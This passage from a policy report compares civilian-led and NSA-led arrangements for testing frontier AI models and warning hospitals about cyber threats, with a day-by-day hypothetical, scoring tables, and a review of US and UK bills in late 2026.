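The rule would be hard to enforce, because an analyst who learns how a model breaks into Windows networks cannot forget it when she moves to a team that attacks them. The NSA could keep test copies on separate computers, log each use, delete the copies afterwards and let its inspector general audit the logs. Those steps would control the files better than they would control the use of what analysts remember. In Britain the rule would also need a change of law or a binding agreement, since GCHQ is currently allowed to use information it receives for any of its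 functions.

### A warning to hospitals

A hypothetical case shows how these reforms could affect a warning. A developer lends the American government a model 30 days before trusted partners are due to receive it. The model takes control of a practice network that imitates a hospital's in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with one in 20 for the best earlier model. Meanwhile, the NSA has intercepted messages in which a criminal gang discusses locking hospitals' files for ransom and asks which AI model to use.

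In the civilian-led design, CAISI leads the tests, an NSA officer works in its offices, and the 72-hour deadline applies. The security-led design follows Executive Order 14409.

| Day | Civilian-led | Security-led |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAISI receives the model | The NSA receives the model |
| 5 | CAISI gets the hospital result and tells the developer and CISA | The NSA gets the hospital result, and its analysts connect it with the gang |
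| 6 | CISA sends hospitals a general warning. The NSA officer finds the messages and asks for a tearline | The NSA consults CISA and two White House advisers about labelling the model |
| 8 | The NSA considers what it can release | The NSA Director labels the model as covered |
| 9 | The NSA supplies a tearline or records a refusal. If it supplies one, CISA tells hospitals about the gang | The NSA may already have released a warning, or may still be considering one |

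The NSA knows both facts a day earlier in the security-led design. It also owns the intercepted messages, so it could clear a full warning on day 5 and let CISA send it on day 6, three days before hospitals would hear about the gang in the civilian-led design. If the gang planned to attack on day 8, hospitals would hear about it before the attack only in the security-led design.

But the order does not require anyone at the NSA to send that warning. Officials might prefer to keep listening without alerting the gang, or they might spend a week agreeing on how to describe a classified result. CAISI, which has no named role, might learn nothing. The developer might not hear either, although with a warning it could search its existing services for the gang's accounts.

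The NSA can also refuse in the civilian-led design, but hospitals would already have received the general warning. CAISI's result is unclassified, so CISA could use it without the NSA's permission, provided it did not name the unreleased model. The weak point is the NSA officer, because if she were on holiday or had no need to know about that gang, perhaps nobody would connect the two facts.

If the benchmark contained nothing like a hospital network, the NSA might miss the model's new ability, and its analysts might go on treating the gang as unskilled. An assessor from outside the NSA might have noticed the gap in the benchmark beforehand.

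Either design could produce a warning that hospitals cannot use. Jam Kraprayoon, one of the researchers whose comments Rosen and O'Brien collected, points out that many hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams, so giving them a powerful model will not by itself make them safer. A useful warning would list the flaws to fix first, the remote logins to switch off, and a phone number for help. CISA and the Department of Health and Human Services, which leads the government's security work with hospitals, are better placed to write such a warning than CAISI or the NSA.

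### Scoring the four degrees of fusion

In the table, 3 is good, 2 is mixed and 1 is poor. E marks a score based on documented cases, and J marks a score based mainly on judgement.

| Degree of fusion | Speed of warning | Quality of assessment | Developers' candour | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies that exchange reports | 1 (E) | 2 (E) | 2 (J) | 3 (E) |
| Exchanged staff | 2 (J) | 2 (J) | 2 (J) | 2 (J) |
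| Standing joint group | 2 (J) | 3 (J) | 2 (J) | 2 (E) |
| Security agency in charge | 3 (J) | 2 (J) | 1 (J) | 1 (E) |

Separate bodies score 1 on speed because Australia's institute heard about the Medicare intrusion four days after the ASD, though that is only one case. Liaison officers can spot a connection on the day a result arrives, but they need an unclassified version of the intelligence before they can tell uncleared colleagues. Members of a joint group know whom to call but may not compare findings between meetings. Putting a security agency in charge scores 3 because the agency can hold both the result and the intelligence, and can release the intelligence itself. There is no public record of the NSA's programme doing this.

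Separate bodies can produce good assessments, as the NCSC did with UK AISI's Zero Energy results, but that work did not depend on secrets about an attacker. A liaison officer can improve the tests, although colleagues may have to take the advice on trust. A joint group scores highest because nuclear, hacking and AI specialists can examine the same model. Such a group can still misjudge a threat, as Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre has. The NSA has excellent hackers, but its benchmark covers only hacking and few people can check it.

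All the candour scores are judgements because nobody has measured candour. No arrangement scores a 3, since developers also withhold information for commercial and legal reasons. Exchanging staff and forming joint groups score the same as keeping the bodies separate because developers kept signing agreements as those links grew. Putting a security agency in charge scores lower because developers cannot tell what else the agency might do with their models.

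Separate institutes score 3 for accountability because they have published their results and sometimes their own mistakes. Exchanging staff would make more of an institute's files secret. The TRAINS Taskforce has publicly named only some of its members. The NSA-led programme has kept its benchmark secret and has not published its framework.

With equal weights, the joint group gets 9 points, separate bodies and exchanged staff get 8 each, and the security-led arrangement gets 7. These gaps are too small to decide between them. If a government gave speed three times the weight of each other criterion, the joint group and the security-led arrangement would tie at 13. Reforms could also change the order. If outside assessors raised the security-led arrangement's quality score by a point, and a published framework raised its accountability score by a point, it would tie with the joint group at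 9 even with equal weights.

A joint group with a civilian chair, liaison officers and a deadline for producing tearlines (versions of classified reports that can be shared more widely) looks like the best starting point. This arrangement keeps an unclassified result that CISA can act on and gives the NSA a reason to respond quickly. The NSA could still run the classified hacking tests, with outside assessors checking them.

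### Bills and reviews in late 2026

Congress has been moving towards both designs at once. While the science committee worked on CAISI, the House intelligence committee approved its annual bill, according to ExecutiveGov. CyberScoop reported that a Republican summary said the bill would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law and expand its role. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a clause permitting the NSA Director to "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate" intelligence related to national security. That could help the NSA assemble and send the hospital warning itself. If all these bills passed, CAISI and the NSA's center would both have a basis in law, but there would be no rule on which one leads.

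The FRONTIER Act would do more to settle who receives reports of serious incidents and who can act on them. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, and the developer could challenge the order in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. Developers might be more candid if they knew the rules in advance, although officials could still try to restrict a model through export controls by citing a different reason.

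Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan began reworking the bill after the Democrats won both houses in November, and may proceed without Obernolte. They also report that a new House caucus on AI safety plans to use members' contacts in companies and the intelligence agencies to assess AI incidents quickly. The caucus would be another body that could receive the same report by several routes.

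Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by early January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) names Mark Warner as a possible chairman of the Senate intelligence committee. If he gets the post, the committee that oversees the NSA will have a chairman who has proposed that NIST, a civilian agency, lead the testing of AI models. President Trump could veto a bill that gave NIST that role.

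Another House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the board could not regulate and that its findings would not expose anyone to liability. If the gang did attack hospitals, such a board could establish who knew what on each day, but it would need members with security clearances to trace the NSA's part.

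The Super Intelligence Force's report, due around the beginning of February 2027, could recommend compulsory incident reports. In Britain, ministers could agree with the Intelligence and Security Committee, without a new law, to add UK AISI to the list of bodies it oversees. A single committee could then ask both the institute and GCHQ about the same warning.
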